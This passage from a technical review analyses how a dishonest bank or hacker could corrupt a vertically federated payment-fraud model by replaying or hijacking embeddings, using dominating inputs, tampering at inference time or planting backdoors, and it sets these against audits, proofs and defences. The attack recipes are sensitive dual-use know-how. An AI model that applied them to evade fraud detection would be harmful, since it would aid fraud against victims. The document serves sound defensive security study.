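A value of −0.5 will not hide every payment. Suppose that the transaction and the sender's account together contribute between 0 and +4, depending on the payment. If Bank B always sends −0.5, the probability of fraud ranges from 0.03 to 0.62, so the other evidence can still trigger an alarm. If Bank B always sends −6, the probability ranges from 0.0001 to 0.007, and nothing that the others report makes a difference. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call an input of this second kind an adversarial dominating input. Formally, an input x* is dominating if

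Var f(x*, x) ≤ ε

Here f is the joint score, x stands for whatever the honest parties might supply, and ε is a small number. An attacker cannot try every possible x, so Pang and colleagues also use a practical test. They pair x* with n test records from the honest party and compute

r(x*) = (1/n) Σ 1[F(x*, xi) = t]

where F is the class that the model chooses, t is the class that the attacker wants, and each match counts as 1. The input is dominating if r is at least 95%, or 99% in a stricter version of the test.

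An ordinary adversarial example is a record an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. In a vertical system, it usually works only with one particular record from the other party. If Bank B alters Ben's data just enough for Anna's payment to pass, the same data may fail when somebody else pays him. A dominating input works regardless of who pays Ben, which makes it useful for a mule account that receives money from many victims.

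Pang and colleagues describe payment as a second motive. Some federated systems pay participants according to how much their data influence each prediction, so a participant whose inputs dominate the others' can collect most of the reward. On credit data, the attacker's estimated share of the influence rose from 46% with normal inputs to 86% with dominating ones.

In an additive model like the one above, dominating inputs always exist if the attacker's features carry some weight and the attacker can report arbitrarily extreme values. The logistic curve is almost flat far from zero, so once Bank B has pushed the sum far enough down, the other contributions barely change the score. Pang and colleagues prove the same result for a simple neural network with a one-layer top model. Dominating inputs may not exist if the attacker's values are limited. For example, if Bank B's contribution can go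 no lower than −0.5, a payment still raises an alarm when the others contribute more than +3.5. In a tree model, the attacker also has no influence over records that never reach one of its own questions.

### Dominating inputs on credit data

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. The one closest to fraud detection has records of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom defaulted. The attacker held 13 features and the honest party 10, and the two parties used a vertical form of logistic regression. The table gives the share of the attacker's records that were dominating or that the attacker could make dominating.

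| Attacker's method | 95% test | 99% test |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the records | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 13.0% | Not reported |
| Random values from the normal range | 52.7% | Not reported |
| Optimised within realistic limits, seeing only the model's output | 54.1% | 41.1% |
| Optimised within realistic limits, with access to the model's gradients | 87.6% | 52.6% |
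| Optimised without limits, seeing only the model's output | 99.0% | 98.3% |

The 99% success rate depends on values no real customer would have. Within realistic limits, an attacker who saw only the output and optimised the values did barely better on the 95% test than one who picked them at random. The comparison slightly disadvantages the optimised attack, which had to stay close to an existing record, while the random values could come from anywhere in the normal range. Still, it suggests that an attacker can achieve a lot on this kind of data without a sophisticated method.

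A quarter of the unaltered records passed the 95% test. Pang and colleagues treat these as false positives and attribute them to the small dataset and the two-class task. Unequal classes probably contributed too. Most customers repay, so a record that looks a little safer than average will produce a "no default" prediction when combined with most of the other party's records.

This effect would be far stronger with payments. On the SWIFT test set, HybridFL raised an alarm for only about 450 of 500,000 transfers, or 0.09%. Because nearly every payment counts as legitimate, almost any honest embedding for an unflagged account would pass even the 99% test. A meaningful test for fraud would include only payments that would have raised an alarm if Bank B had told the truth, and none of the percentages in the table comes from such a test.

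The attack also requires some knowledge of the honest party's data. In the main version, the attacker has about 20 of the honest party's records, which it gets from accomplices who are customers of both parties. The accomplices make small changes to their data at the honest party, and the attacker observes how the joint prediction changes. Criminals could open accounts at Bank A for this purpose and vary the number of payments they make, but they could not change an account's age at will.

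In another version, the attacker knows only the range of each of the honest party's features and makes up 20 records. This worked equally well on the credit data (54.0%), but on handwritten digits success fell from 33.9% to 15.5%. The attack fails if the attacker knows nothing about the honest party's data. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the honest party might also discover the attack by investigating its customers' records.

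They tried three defences:

- A detector that sorts the attacker's embeddings into clusters was right 72% of the time on the credit data. The test had equal numbers of dominating and normal inputs, and whoever tunes the detector needs known examples of both.
- Adversarial training, which teaches the model to resist ordinary adversarial examples, had mixed results. For an attacker with access to gradients, success on the 95% test rose from 87.6% to 96.0%, while on the 99% test it fell from 52.6% to 40.8%.
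- Retraining the model on dominating inputs that had already come to light neutralised 64% of them on handwritten digits and 94% on small photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The third defence gives the honest parties more weight. In a payment system this would only shift the risk, because a hacker who later broke into Bank A would control embeddings that had gained more influence on the joint fraud score.

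Institutions can also search for dominating inputs before deploying a system. Pang and colleagues adapted fuzzing, which software testers use to find faults by feeding a program many altered inputs. The honest party reports a single number showing how much its data influenced each prediction, and the search keeps the alterations that reduce that number. Starting from 500 credit records, the search took two hours to find 235 inputs that passed the 95% test. Because the method relies on every participant reporting its influence truthfully, it is suited to assessing a design, not to catching a dishonest bank.

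### Hijacking a model with a tenth of the features

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a party with few features has too little influence on the model to do harm, using attackers that held between 10% and 90% of the features. (This is not the group behind the secure-aggregation system described earlier.) The attacker is a passive party that replaces its own embedding, for instance to sell loan approvals to applicants who do not qualify.

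In replay, the simpler of their two attacks, the attacker searches its records for one that the joint model confidently puts in the class the attacker wants, and saves that record's embedding. It later sends this embedding in place of the true one. For example, Bank B would send the embedding of an account that the model confidently classes as legitimate whenever the network requested the embedding for Ben's account.

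In the generation attack, the attacker builds a stronger embedding v by trial and error. For each number in the embedding, it asks for the joint prediction twice, once with the number slightly higher and once with it slightly lower, and estimates

gi ≈ [ℓ(v + h·ei) − ℓ(v − h·ei)] / 2h

Here h is a small step, ei selects the i-th number, and ℓ is the probability of the strongest unwanted class minus that of the wanted one. In the additive example, Bank B could raise its value from 2.50 to 2.51 and see a fraud probability of 0.819, then lower it to 2.49 and see 0.816, which shows that it should go lower. The attacker prepares the embedding in advance and can reuse it for many records, which matters when an applicant gets only one attempt.

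An attacker with few features can add a poisoning step. During training, it adds the same random pattern to its embeddings for some records that it knows belong to the wanted class. The top model then learns to associate the pattern with that class and pays more attention to the attacker. (Backdoors rely on such patterns alone, but here the pattern mostly serves to strengthen the other two attacks.)

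In the best-known result, from Qiu and colleagues, an attacker with 10% of the features succeeded close to 90% of the time on a two-class task. This attacker used the poisoning step, saw the model's output probabilities and knew the labels of about 1% of the training records in the target class. The paper does not name the dataset behind the 90% figure.

One of the datasets contains financial data on 6,819 Taiwanese companies, some of which went bankrupt. An attacker holding 10% of the dataset's 95 features used the generation attack to make bankrupt companies look solvent more than 99% of the time. Without poisoning, the attacker succeeded nearly 99% of the time if it held more than 30% of the features.

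An attacker who sees no probabilities can train a substitute model on its own features and use it to design the embedding. This requires labels from every class, again for about 1% of the training records. The attack was weaker without the probabilities, but it was still effective on two-class tasks when the attacker held more than 30% of the features.

### From bankruptcies to payments

The bankruptcy result comes from unusually favourable data. Qiu and colleagues balanced the classes by oversampling, which adds extra records of the rare class, before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies or near-copies of the same bankrupt company's record could appear in both. A company's financial ratios also tend to overlap, so ten of them may contain most of the information in the other 85. The payment network has no data that overlaps in this way with a bank's warning flag.

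Because fraud is rare, an attacker trying to hide it can easily find the examples of legitimate payments needed for the poisoning step. With 903 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, payments picked at random would almost always be legitimate. But the rarity of fraud would probably also make the poisoning less effective, because a pattern that appears only on legitimate payments gives the model very little information when nearly all payments are legitimate, and the gradients from such payments are tiny. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

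The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. Qiu and colleagues allowed 300 steps with two queries each, although the bankruptcy attack needed only 200 queries to succeed almost every time when the attacker held 30% of the features. Their embeddings contained 16 numbers, but HybridFL used 64 on the SWIFT data, so testing each of those 64 once would take 128 queries.

Each query must also use a record that the model confidently puts in the class the attacker wants to escape. For Bank B, these would be payments that look clearly fraudulent, so most of the queries would set off alarms until the attack began to work. A campaign of 600 queries could more than double the roughly 450 alarms that HybridFL raised over the whole SWIFT test set.

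Bank B would not necessarily see the model's scores either. Qiu and colleagues argue that participants often have good reason to receive the model's probabilities, such as working out what each party's data are worth. But no message in HybridFL carries a score to a bank. Bank B might see only whether a payment went through, which is too little to reveal that a small change moved the probability from 0.819 to 0.816. Withholding scores from the banks therefore makes the generation attack much harder with almost no drawback, but it does not stop a bank from replaying the embedding of a clean account.

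### How much influence one party has

Qiu and colleagues tested two defences, one of which was normalisation. It rescales every party's embedding to a similar size, so no party can control the result by sending huge numbers. Normalisation reduced the generation attack on the bankruptcy data from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features. On handwritten digits, it completely stopped an attacker with 30% of the features. But attackers with more than half of the features remained effective. Normalisation also wouldn't stop Bank B from sending the −0.5 in the first table, which is already an ordinary value.

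Dropout randomly switches off parts of the top model during training to stop it memorising particular patterns. It made little difference to the attacks on the bankruptcy data. With 90% of the values switched off, the replay attack became more successful. Qiu and colleagues think this happened because dropout weakened the honest party's features too. On images, heavy dropout defeated the generation attack but also ruined the model.

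The two studies seem to have conflicting results on whether adding participants makes a system safer. When Pang and colleagues increased the number of participants from two to five in tests on handwritten digits, the success rate of realistic dominating inputs fell from 34.5% to 3.2%. Qiu and colleagues found that attack success tended to rise as they increased the number from two to ten.

The difference comes from how they divided the features. Pang and colleagues gave the attacker a smaller share each time. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share at 10% and split up the honest party's 90%, so the attacker no longer faced one dominant opponent. The result seems to depend on the attacker's influence relative to that of the others.

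The number of features a party holds is only a rough measure of its influence. Qiu and colleagues also used a dataset of Android apps, in which one party held each app's text description and the other held a table of the permissions it requested. The replay attack succeeded every time for an attacker with the table and 22% of the time for one with the text. The generation attack succeeded every time for both. In payment fraud, a single flag on Ben's account could likewise matter more than a dozen figures about the transaction.

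Adding more banks to a payment network would not reduce Bank B's influence over Ben's account, because each transfer still involves one sending bank and one receiving bank.

### Attacking several participants

The attacker in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an outsider rather than a participant. It can read and change messages on the connections between the parties and the server, but has the resources to control only a few connections at a time. It knows nothing in advance about the models or the test data. It sees the prediction for each record, and it can submit the same record several times because the system allows repeated queries in case a message gets lost.

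The attacker may change each number in an embedding only slightly, so that a simple check for unusual values does not detect the change. The limit is a fraction β of the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in the embeddings it controls. If these numbers range from −1 to 3 and β is 0.1, each can change by at most 0.4.

Yao and colleagues study how an attacker should choose which connections to attack. An attacker who can control two of ten parties has 45 possible pairs to choose from, and one who can control three of 100 has 161,700 combinations. They treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of many slot machines by playing them. In each round, the attacker picks a combination, attacks a batch of records and notes the success rate. The attacker stops trying combinations whose best results suggest that they cannot match the current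 leader's average. In experiments on four types of task, this method found the best combination faster than every alternative they tried.

A payment network could largely shut out this attacker by encrypting and authenticating its connections, which would stop an outsider from reading or altering embeddings. A hacker inside several banks could still use the method, but would have little need for it. Yao and colleagues assume that every party contributes to every record, so the attacker has to find out which parties matter. In a payment system, criminals can choose where to open their accounts. A hacker who controls Banks B and C can move money from an account at one to an account at the other, so that only the network's own embedding is genuine. In the additive example, two false values of −0.5 lower the probability of fraud from 0.82 to 0.06.

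The table compares what the attacks require with what they achieved.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Data | Main result | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominating inputs (Pang and colleagues) | The joint predictions, and about 20 of the other party's records or the ranges of its features | Credit-card defaults and five other datasets | 54% of credit records within realistic limits, 99% without limits | Clustering, adversarial training, retraining |
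| Hijacking with probabilities (Qiu and colleagues) | The model's output probabilities | Bankruptcies, advertising clicks, film reviews and images | Nearly 99% on two-class tasks with more than 30% of the features | Not tested separately |
| Hijacking with probabilities and poisoning (Qiu and colleagues) | The same, plus 1% of the labels in the wanted class | The same, plus Android apps | Over 99% on bankruptcies with 10% of the features | Normalisation, dropout |
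| Hijacking with labels only (Qiu and colleagues) | 1% of the labels from all classes | Bankruptcies, advertising clicks, film reviews and images | Effective on two-class tasks with more than 30% of the features | Not tested separately |
| Choosing which connections to corrupt (Yao and colleagues) | Control of some connections, the predictions and repeated queries | Four types of task | Found the best combination faster than the alternatives | Common defences against adversarial examples |

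### What would work against a real fraud detector

None of these experiments used payment fraud data, and several of the attacks would be harder to carry out on bank records, where most fields accept only certain values. For example, an account has one of a dozen status codes, and its age cannot be negative. These rules restrict an attacker who can edit only the records, but not one who controls the encoder's output, because the network that computes the joint score receives that output rather than the fields.

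Fixed fields can still help the network in a very simple system. HyFL has at most twelve possible embeddings, so the network would recognise an invented one immediately, but a dishonest bank can reuse one of the twelve.

Replay is therefore the attack most likely to still work on real payments. It needs very few queries, and it produces embeddings that an honest bank might send. In the experiments, the attacker used the model's probabilities to find a suitable record. Without those probabilities, Bank B could choose an old account with steady activity and no flags.

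The HybridFL results give a rough idea of the possible damage. If both banks involved in every fraud sent the embeddings of clean accounts, recall might fall from 75% to about the 19% that the network achieved alone. It could fall further, because the top model has learned to treat a clean account as evidence that a payment is legitimate. The network could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm. A single dishonest bank would do less damage, since the other bank's warning would still affect the score.

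Delayed labels would hinder an attacker who needs them to train a substitute model, but they hinder the network more. Anna may not notice for weeks that she has been cheated. Until she complains, Ben's payments look correctly approved, and Bank B can keep sending the same false embedding.

Human review also gives the network limited protection, because analysts normally examine only the payments that the model flags. They could catch a bank that made legitimate payments look fraudulent, but they would not see a fraudulent payment that Bank B had made look legitimate. To detect that, they would have to examine some approved payments too, or compare Bank B's answers with what later happened to its accounts.

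## Auditing a participant's answers

A payment network that doubts Bank B's answers can have some of the calculations repeated and compare the results. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that does this in protected hardware on the bank's own machine, so the network never sees the account data. The paper also describes an attack designed to test the audit.

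### Tampering that starts after training

In the attack, called VeFIT, a passive party trains honestly and lies only when the system scores new records. In the example that Huang and colleagues give, the active party is a bank that issues credit cards. It pays a payment company for each answer about a customer's device and behaviour. The payment company attacks in three steps:

1. It infers some labels from the gradients it received during training and uses them to train a substitute for the bank's top model. In the experiments it had 10% of the labels.
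2. It searches for two fixed changes, one to its data and one to the weights of its bottom model, that make the substitute model go wrong.
3. During live scoring, it applies these changes to any record it wants to falsify. It doesn't have to work out a new change for each record, so false answers take no longer than honest ones.

The search in the second step minimises

λ1 · ‖ĥ − h‖ − λ2 · log(1 − p)

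where h is the true embedding, ĥ is the false one and p is the probability that the substitute model gives to the correct answer. The first term keeps the false embedding close to the true one, and the second rewards mistakes. The constants λ1 and λ2 set the balance between them.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with every answer falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
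| Card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 66.99% | 34.67% |

Accuracy falls by an average of 34.49 percentage points. The largest fall is on card fraud, to 48.64%, but Huang and colleagues had added synthetic frauds until about half of the records were fraudulent, so random guessing would score about the same. Their figures also combine missed frauds and false alarms. If a real detector were wrong about half of all legitimate payments, the network would notice within minutes, so a hacker at Bank B would do better to falsify only the answers about Ben.

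Three existing detectors, which look for unusual embeddings, did little better than chance when half of the answers were false. On the card data, they caught 23% to 30% of the false answers, and 54% to 59% of their alarms were correct. VFLIP caught the most false answers but also flagged about 26% of the honest ones. If only 1% of answers were false, about one in 84 of its alarms would be correct.

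These detectors were built to find poisoning during training and may do better against other attacks. In *HASSLE*'s tests, VFLIP was among the most effective defences against a hijacking attack. Two simpler measures of abnormality failed there because even the most unusual false embedding was within one standard deviation of the average.

### Repeating a sample of the calculations

The audit, VeFIA, relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. An outsider can verify remotely which program is running in it. Enclaves are slow, so an independent company, the coordinator, does part of the work on faster computers. Applied to the running example, the audit works as follows:

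1. Before entity alignment, the enclave at Bank B computes a hash of the bank's data, a short fingerprint that changes if any value changes.
2. After training, Bank B puts the first layers of its bottom model in the enclave and sends the remaining layers to the coordinator. Noise added to the numbers that pass between them limits what the coordinator can learn about the accounts.
3. The network tests this divided model on records with known labels. If the model is accurate enough, the enclave stores a hash of its weights.
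4. When the network requests embeddings, Bank B computes all of them on its ordinary hardware. The network secretly sends the enclave the identifiers of a random sample.
5. The enclave checks the data and weights against the stored hashes and runs the first layers. The coordinator runs the rest.
6. The network compares the results with Bank B's answers. If any differ, it can stop using the bank's answers and reclaim its fees.

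In the experiments, the audit identified every false answer in its sample and flagged no honest ones as false. An enclave and an ordinary processor may round numbers differently, which could make an honest answer look false, but Huang and colleagues found no such cases.

The network audits a sample of answers, sized so that the audit takes as long as the bank's ordinary calculation. The audit therefore doesn't delay scoring, although an alarm may come after the money has moved. On the card data, the network could check 39.6% of 170,589 answers in about seven seconds. On the two image datasets, which need larger models, it could check only about 0.4%. The noise lowered accuracy on card fraud from 97.97% to 97.50%. Bank B also needs a suitable processor, and somebody has to pay the coordinator.

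Huang and colleagues report that the audit detects tampering with 99.99% probability once more than 5.4% of answers are false. That threshold is an average over four datasets and mostly reflects the image datasets, where it is 10% to 11%. On the card data it is about 0.01%, or 18 false answers.

The guarantee holds only if the coordinator does not collude with the bank and the enclave is secure. Huang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer what an enclave is doing from signals such as timing or memory use. This exclusion matters because the enclave must load records from Bank B's storage. A hacker who could see which records it loads might answer honestly about those records and lie about the rest.

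### Proofs instead of trusted hardware

A bank could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer to show, without revealing its data, that it calculated the answer correctly. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes such proofs for both sides of a split neural network. However, the proofs it describes cover a weighted update of model parameters, not the step that turns account data into an embedding. In tests on CIFAR-10, proofs took longer to produce and verify as the number of participants and the size of the calculation grew.

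*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. For example, one proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes. A bank's encoder is far smaller, so a full proof might be practical.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster check that takes milliseconds. The party that runs the model commits to all its intermediate values, and the client verifies a few of them along a random path from the output back to the input. But the client in their design knows the input, whereas the payment network doesn't know what is in Bank B's records about Ben. The check also reveals the verified values to the client.

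### How many answers to check

If a share q of Bank B's answers is false, n random checks catch at least one false answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table gives the number of checks needed for two levels of certainty.

| What Bank B falsifies | q | Checks for 99% | Checks for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second answer | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| One answer in 20 | 5% | 90 | 180 |
| One answer in 100 | 1% | 459 | 917 |
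| Only answers about frauds, at the rate in the SWIFT data | 1/904 | about 4,160 | about 8,320 |

Even 4,160 checks may be practical for a network that handles millions of payments. But the last row assumes that Bank B lies about every fraud, and a hacker who protects only Ben's account would lie far less often.

Suppose a participant falsifies five answers out of 50,000. If the network checks a share w of all answers, it catches him with a probability of about 1 − (1 − w)^5. This probability is 92% if the network checks 39.6% of answers, as in the card experiment, but only 5% if it checks 1%. To reach 99%, the network would have to check about 60%.

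Anchuri and colleagues point out that penalties can make up for a small sample. If the network checks 1% of answers and each lie earns 5,000 euros, lying loses money on average once the penalty exceeds 500,000 euros. This may deter a dishonest bank, but it won't deter a hacker, because the bank would pay the penalty.

The network can also focus its checks on risky payments. Suppose the 1% of payments that look riskiest from the network's own data include half of all frauds, so that about 5.5% of the payments in this group are fraudulent. If Bank B lies about every fraudulent payment, 81 random checks within the group give a 99% chance of catching it, compared with 4,160 among all payments. An anomaly detector applied to the same group would still raise false alarms, but repeating the calculation should not lead the network to accuse an honest bank.

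But Bank B also knows the amount and time of each payment, so a hacker could guess which ones look risky and lie only about the others. The network therefore also needs to check some payments at random. It can skip those for which no plausible answer from Bank B would have raised an alarm, since lying about them would have gained nothing.

### Correct calculations on false data

The audit can show that Bank B ran the agreed model on its stored data, but not that the data were accurate. If a hacker changes the flag on Ben's account from 05 to 00 before the enclave computes its hash, the enclave and the bank will compute the same embedding, and the bank's answer will pass the audit.

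Huang and colleagues argue that a bank has little to gain from falsifying data this early. The bank doesn't yet know which records the network will use, and widespread changes would make the model so inaccurate that the network would refuse to work with it. This reasoning is sound for widespread changes, but falsifying the flag on one mule account would have no visible effect on accuracy.

Payment data pose a further problem because the audit assumes that the records to be scored exist before training. A customer may have opened an account last week, and the number of payments they received in the past 24 hours changes constantly. The enclave would have to compute a new hash after every update, and each hash would match whatever the bank had just entered, even if it was false.

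Alaa and colleagues suggest giving honest participants a few validated inputs that attackers don't know. A payment network could adapt this idea by opening test accounts at Bank B and checking what the bank reports about them. This might expose a bank that falsifies many records, but it wouldn't catch a hacker who lies only about Ben.

Cryptography can at least stop a bank from changing its answers later. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes how a data provider can prove which data it used in a calculation without revealing them. If Bank B had committed to code 00 for Ben's account on a day when its internal files showed 05, a supervisor with access to those files could show that the bank had lied. If the hacker had changed the files too, the supervisor would need outside evidence, such as complaints from Ben's victims.

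### When encryption hides the answer

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats verifiability and privacy as separate properties, but protecting one can make the other harder to achieve. In Qiu and colleagues' 2023 secure-aggregation system, the parties mask their contributions during both training and scoring. In the earlier example, an enclave that repeated Bank B's calculation would get −0.3, but the aggregator would have received the masked value, −7.3, so the network couldn't compare the two directly.

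An audit could avoid this problem by giving the enclave the secrets from which Bank B generates its masks. The enclave could then add the same masks and produce −7.3, and the network could confirm the match without learning the true value. The enclave would have to run the whole bottom model, since the coordinator would otherwise see the unmasked result. Huang and colleagues did not test this combination.

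Recent work on vertical systems has mostly added secrecy. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri et al., 2026) gives fraud detection by banks and credit-card companies as an example use. In its design, each participant splits its embedding into random-looking shares for three servers, which train the joint model without any of them seeing the embedding. The design also adds noise for differential privacy. The paper assumes that all participants are honest-but-curious and says that stronger cryptographic components could protect against a malicious server. Those components would ensure that the servers calculated correctly, but Bank B could still give them shares of a false embedding.

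*Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026), which includes a test on fraud data, trains embeddings to hide which participant produced them. A model used to identify the source was right 31.1% of the time, slightly below the chance level of 33.3%. Hiding the source helps privacy, but it may also remove the patterns a network would use to detect a change in Bank B's answers.

Work that combines secrecy with checks more often concerns horizontal systems. *VFEFL* (2025) and *PRoVeFL* (2026) aim to keep updates private while protecting the joint model from malicious participants. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) limits its robust aggregation to simple operations that a zero-knowledge proof can cover efficiently, and reports that it still resists attacks well. Like a median, such methods could protect only the averaging of encoders in HybridFL.

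*Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (2020) had already combined the two aims for vertical systems. In its protocol, the parties keep their data encrypted and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they did their local calculations correctly, even if all but one of them collude. Such proofs could expose the false sums that SecureBoost accepts, but not a false account age that the bank had entered from the start.

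Banks that send embeddings could also prove that each hidden number lies within a normal range. Huang and colleagues reject zero-knowledge proofs as too slow for live scoring. However, the systems they cite prove statements about whole model updates, while an embedding in HybridFL has only 64 numbers. A range proof would rule out an extreme value such as −6, but not an ordinary one such as −0.5.

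## Backdoors and the 2026 re-test of published attacks

A bank that is dishonest during training can try to plant a backdoor that makes the model approve payments with a certain trigger. If the bank starts lying only after training, it can't change the model, so withholding its warning may not hide a payment that already looks suspicious.

### How a bank without labels could plant a backdoor

An attacker who controls a whole training set can put a trigger on fraudulent payments and relabel them as legitimate. A passive party cannot do this, as Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) explain in *BadVFL*, because it neither sees the labels nor can change them. It has to put the trigger on records that already have the label it wants. Zhao and colleagues found that published attacks follow much the same outline:

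1. The attacker obtains the labels of a few training records and infers others, for example from the gradients it receives.
2. It chooses a trigger, which is a change either to its raw data or to its embedding.
3. During training, it adds the trigger to records that it believes have the target label, until the top model relies on the pattern.

Suppose Bank B's embedding contains a second number that is normally 0. During training, Bank B sets it to 1 (the trigger) for some payments it knows are legitimate, and the number gets a weight of, say, −4. In the earlier example, Anna's payment to Ben had a sum of 1.5 and a fraud probability of 0.82 when Bank B told the truth. With the trigger, the sum falls to −2.5 and the probability to 0.08, even though Bank B still reports everything suspicious about Ben's account. Payments without the trigger keep their usual scores.

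Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, express the attacker's goal as a loss to minimise over the training records. For two parties, its main part is

L(f(e1, e2), y) + L(f(e1, e2*), t)

Here e2 is the attacker's honest embedding, e2* is the same embedding with the trigger, y is the true label and t is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary records, and the second trains it to output t when the trigger is present. The attacker cannot calculate this loss, because it has only its own data and the gradients the active party returns. It can only choose what it sends and how it updates its own bottom model.

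An older method, described in the 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues, works on the bottom model instead. The attacker replaces the gradient for a record containing the trigger with the gradient for a clean record from the target class, so the attacker's bottom model learns to treat the two records alike.

*VILLAIN*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), is one of the best-known attacks. Some of its developers worked at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and their conference slides list credit as an application. VILLAIN puts its trigger in the embedding and needs one known record with the target label. Bai and colleagues report that it withstands popular defences, including some designed against it.

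### Nine attacks under one setup

BVBench, a benchmark Zhao and colleagues published in August 2026, tests nine attacks and eight defences under the same training settings, whereas earlier papers each used their own models and settings. It includes CIFAR-10, whose photographs researchers have to split artificially, and five datasets whose features naturally come from several sources, none of them financial. All the models are neural networks, so the results do not cover decision trees such as SecureBoost's.

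The baseline for the average success rate is 1/C, where C is the number of classes, because a trigger that has no effect would still score this much. For each target answer, Zhao and colleagues take the share of records in every true class that receive this answer, including the target class itself, and average the shares. They then average over all possible targets. If the trigger has no effect, each record still receives one answer, so with three classes the success rates for the three targets add up to 100% and average 33.3%.

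| Dataset | Type of data | Classes | Parties | Useless trigger | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 10 | 2 | 10.0% | 52.3% |
| Satellite | Satellite images | 4 | 16 | 25.0% | 37.3% |
| KUHAR | Motion sensors | 18 | 2 | 5.6% | 20.5% |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings | 5 | 3 | 20.0% | 49.5% |
| Vehicle | Sound and vibration sensors | 3 | 2 | 33.3% | 73.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | Features computed from images | 2 | 5 | 50.0% | 82.8% |

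On KUHAR, six of the nine attacks scored below 8%, little better than a trigger that does nothing. On Vehicle, six attacks exceeded 87% without reducing the model's ordinary performance, which Zhao and colleagues measured by F1 score averaged over the classes. On NUS-WIDE, five attacks exceeded 94%, including the attack by Xuan and colleagues, which reached 99.2% on that dataset but 6.8% on KUHAR.

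The 82.8% average on NUS-WIDE overstates the attack's effect because it includes records already in the target class. If all of those records kept their answer, about 66% of the other records received the attacker's answer, including some that the model would have misclassified without the attack.

KUHAR and Vehicle are a useful comparison because both are tabular datasets split between two parties, and Zhao and colleagues used the same neural network design for both. The main differences are that KUHAR has six times as many classes and about a quarter as many records. Fraud detection has two classes and plenty of records, so the high attack success rates on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE are probably a better guide to fraud detection than the failures on KUHAR.

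Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong across datasets. BackSplitVFL, an embedding attack from 2024, comes close, scoring at least 72% on all six datasets and 100% on Satellite. However, it lowered the F1 score on Satellite from 66.8% to 57.2%, and its embeddings were easy to detect.

Other attacks were erratic. On the Vehicle dataset, the success rate of the BAEVFL attack fell from 100% to 0% after one more pass through the data, and was back at 100% two passes later. A success rate measured only at the end of training can therefore depend on chance.

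### Why the same attack succeeds in one paper and fails in another

VILLAIN did badly in BVBench, scoring 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% on NUS-WIDE, about what a trigger with no effect would score. On KUHAR it scored 0.04% and cut the model's F1 score from 62.9% to 12.4%, so it damaged the model without controlling its predictions.

In *HASSLE*, He and Chang tested the same attack with two parties and got much better results, up to 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and about 96% on Income, a set of census records classified by whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

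Label knowledge probably explains much of the difference. He and Chang gave every attack a list of training records with the target label. When they tested VILLAIN's own label-inference method on Income, fewer than 4% of the records it selected had the target label. The trigger seems to work if the attacker puts it on records with that label, but VILLAIN often cannot find them. The models and training settings also differed between the two studies.

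Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of label quality with LFBA, a 2025 attack that does not assume perfect labels. On the Vehicle dataset, lowering label quality by 20% could cut the attack's success rate by more than 25%. On the Satellite dataset, the attack failed even with perfect labels, so something other than label inference must have caused the failure.

BVBench may also underestimate some attacks. Zhao and colleagues took settings from the original papers or tuned them on CIFAR-10, then used them on every dataset. An attacker who could tune the settings to each dataset might do better. An attacking bank would have difficulty testing settings in advance, though, because it has neither the network's data nor its top model.

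### How well the defences held

BVBench evaluates each defence on three measures: the model's performance on ordinary records, the attack success rate, and the model's performance on records with the trigger. The third matters because a defended model can avoid giving the attacker's chosen answer for a triggered record and still give a wrong one. No defence did well on all three measures across the datasets.

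On the Vehicle dataset, for example, VFLMonitor lowered average attack success from 73.7% to 29.0%, slightly below the rate for a trigger that has no effect. But the F1 score on attacked records was only 31.8%, and the score on ordinary records fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

The picture is better on NUS-WIDE, the only dataset with two classes. The table gives averages over the nine attacks.

| Defence | F1 on ordinary records | Attack success | F1 on attacked records |
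|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| VFLIP | 41.9% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| VFLMonitor | 76.7% | 60.1% | 73.2% |
| GBD | 74.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| Noise in the gradients | 75.9% | 54.4% | 71.6% |
| Normalised embeddings | 76.7% | 54.0% | 68.3% |

A useless trigger scores 50%, so an average of 54.4% means that gradient noise and normalisation removed most of the attacks' average effect. They also lowered ordinary performance by about two points. However, one of the attacks could still work, because the average would be the same if eight attacks scored 50% and the ninth scored 90%.

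These two defences worked less well on other datasets. Gradient noise reduced the F1 score on PTB-XL from 41.9% to 14.2%. Normalisation left attack success on Vehicle practically unchanged, at 73.8%. A network would therefore have to test a defence on its own payment data before relying on it.

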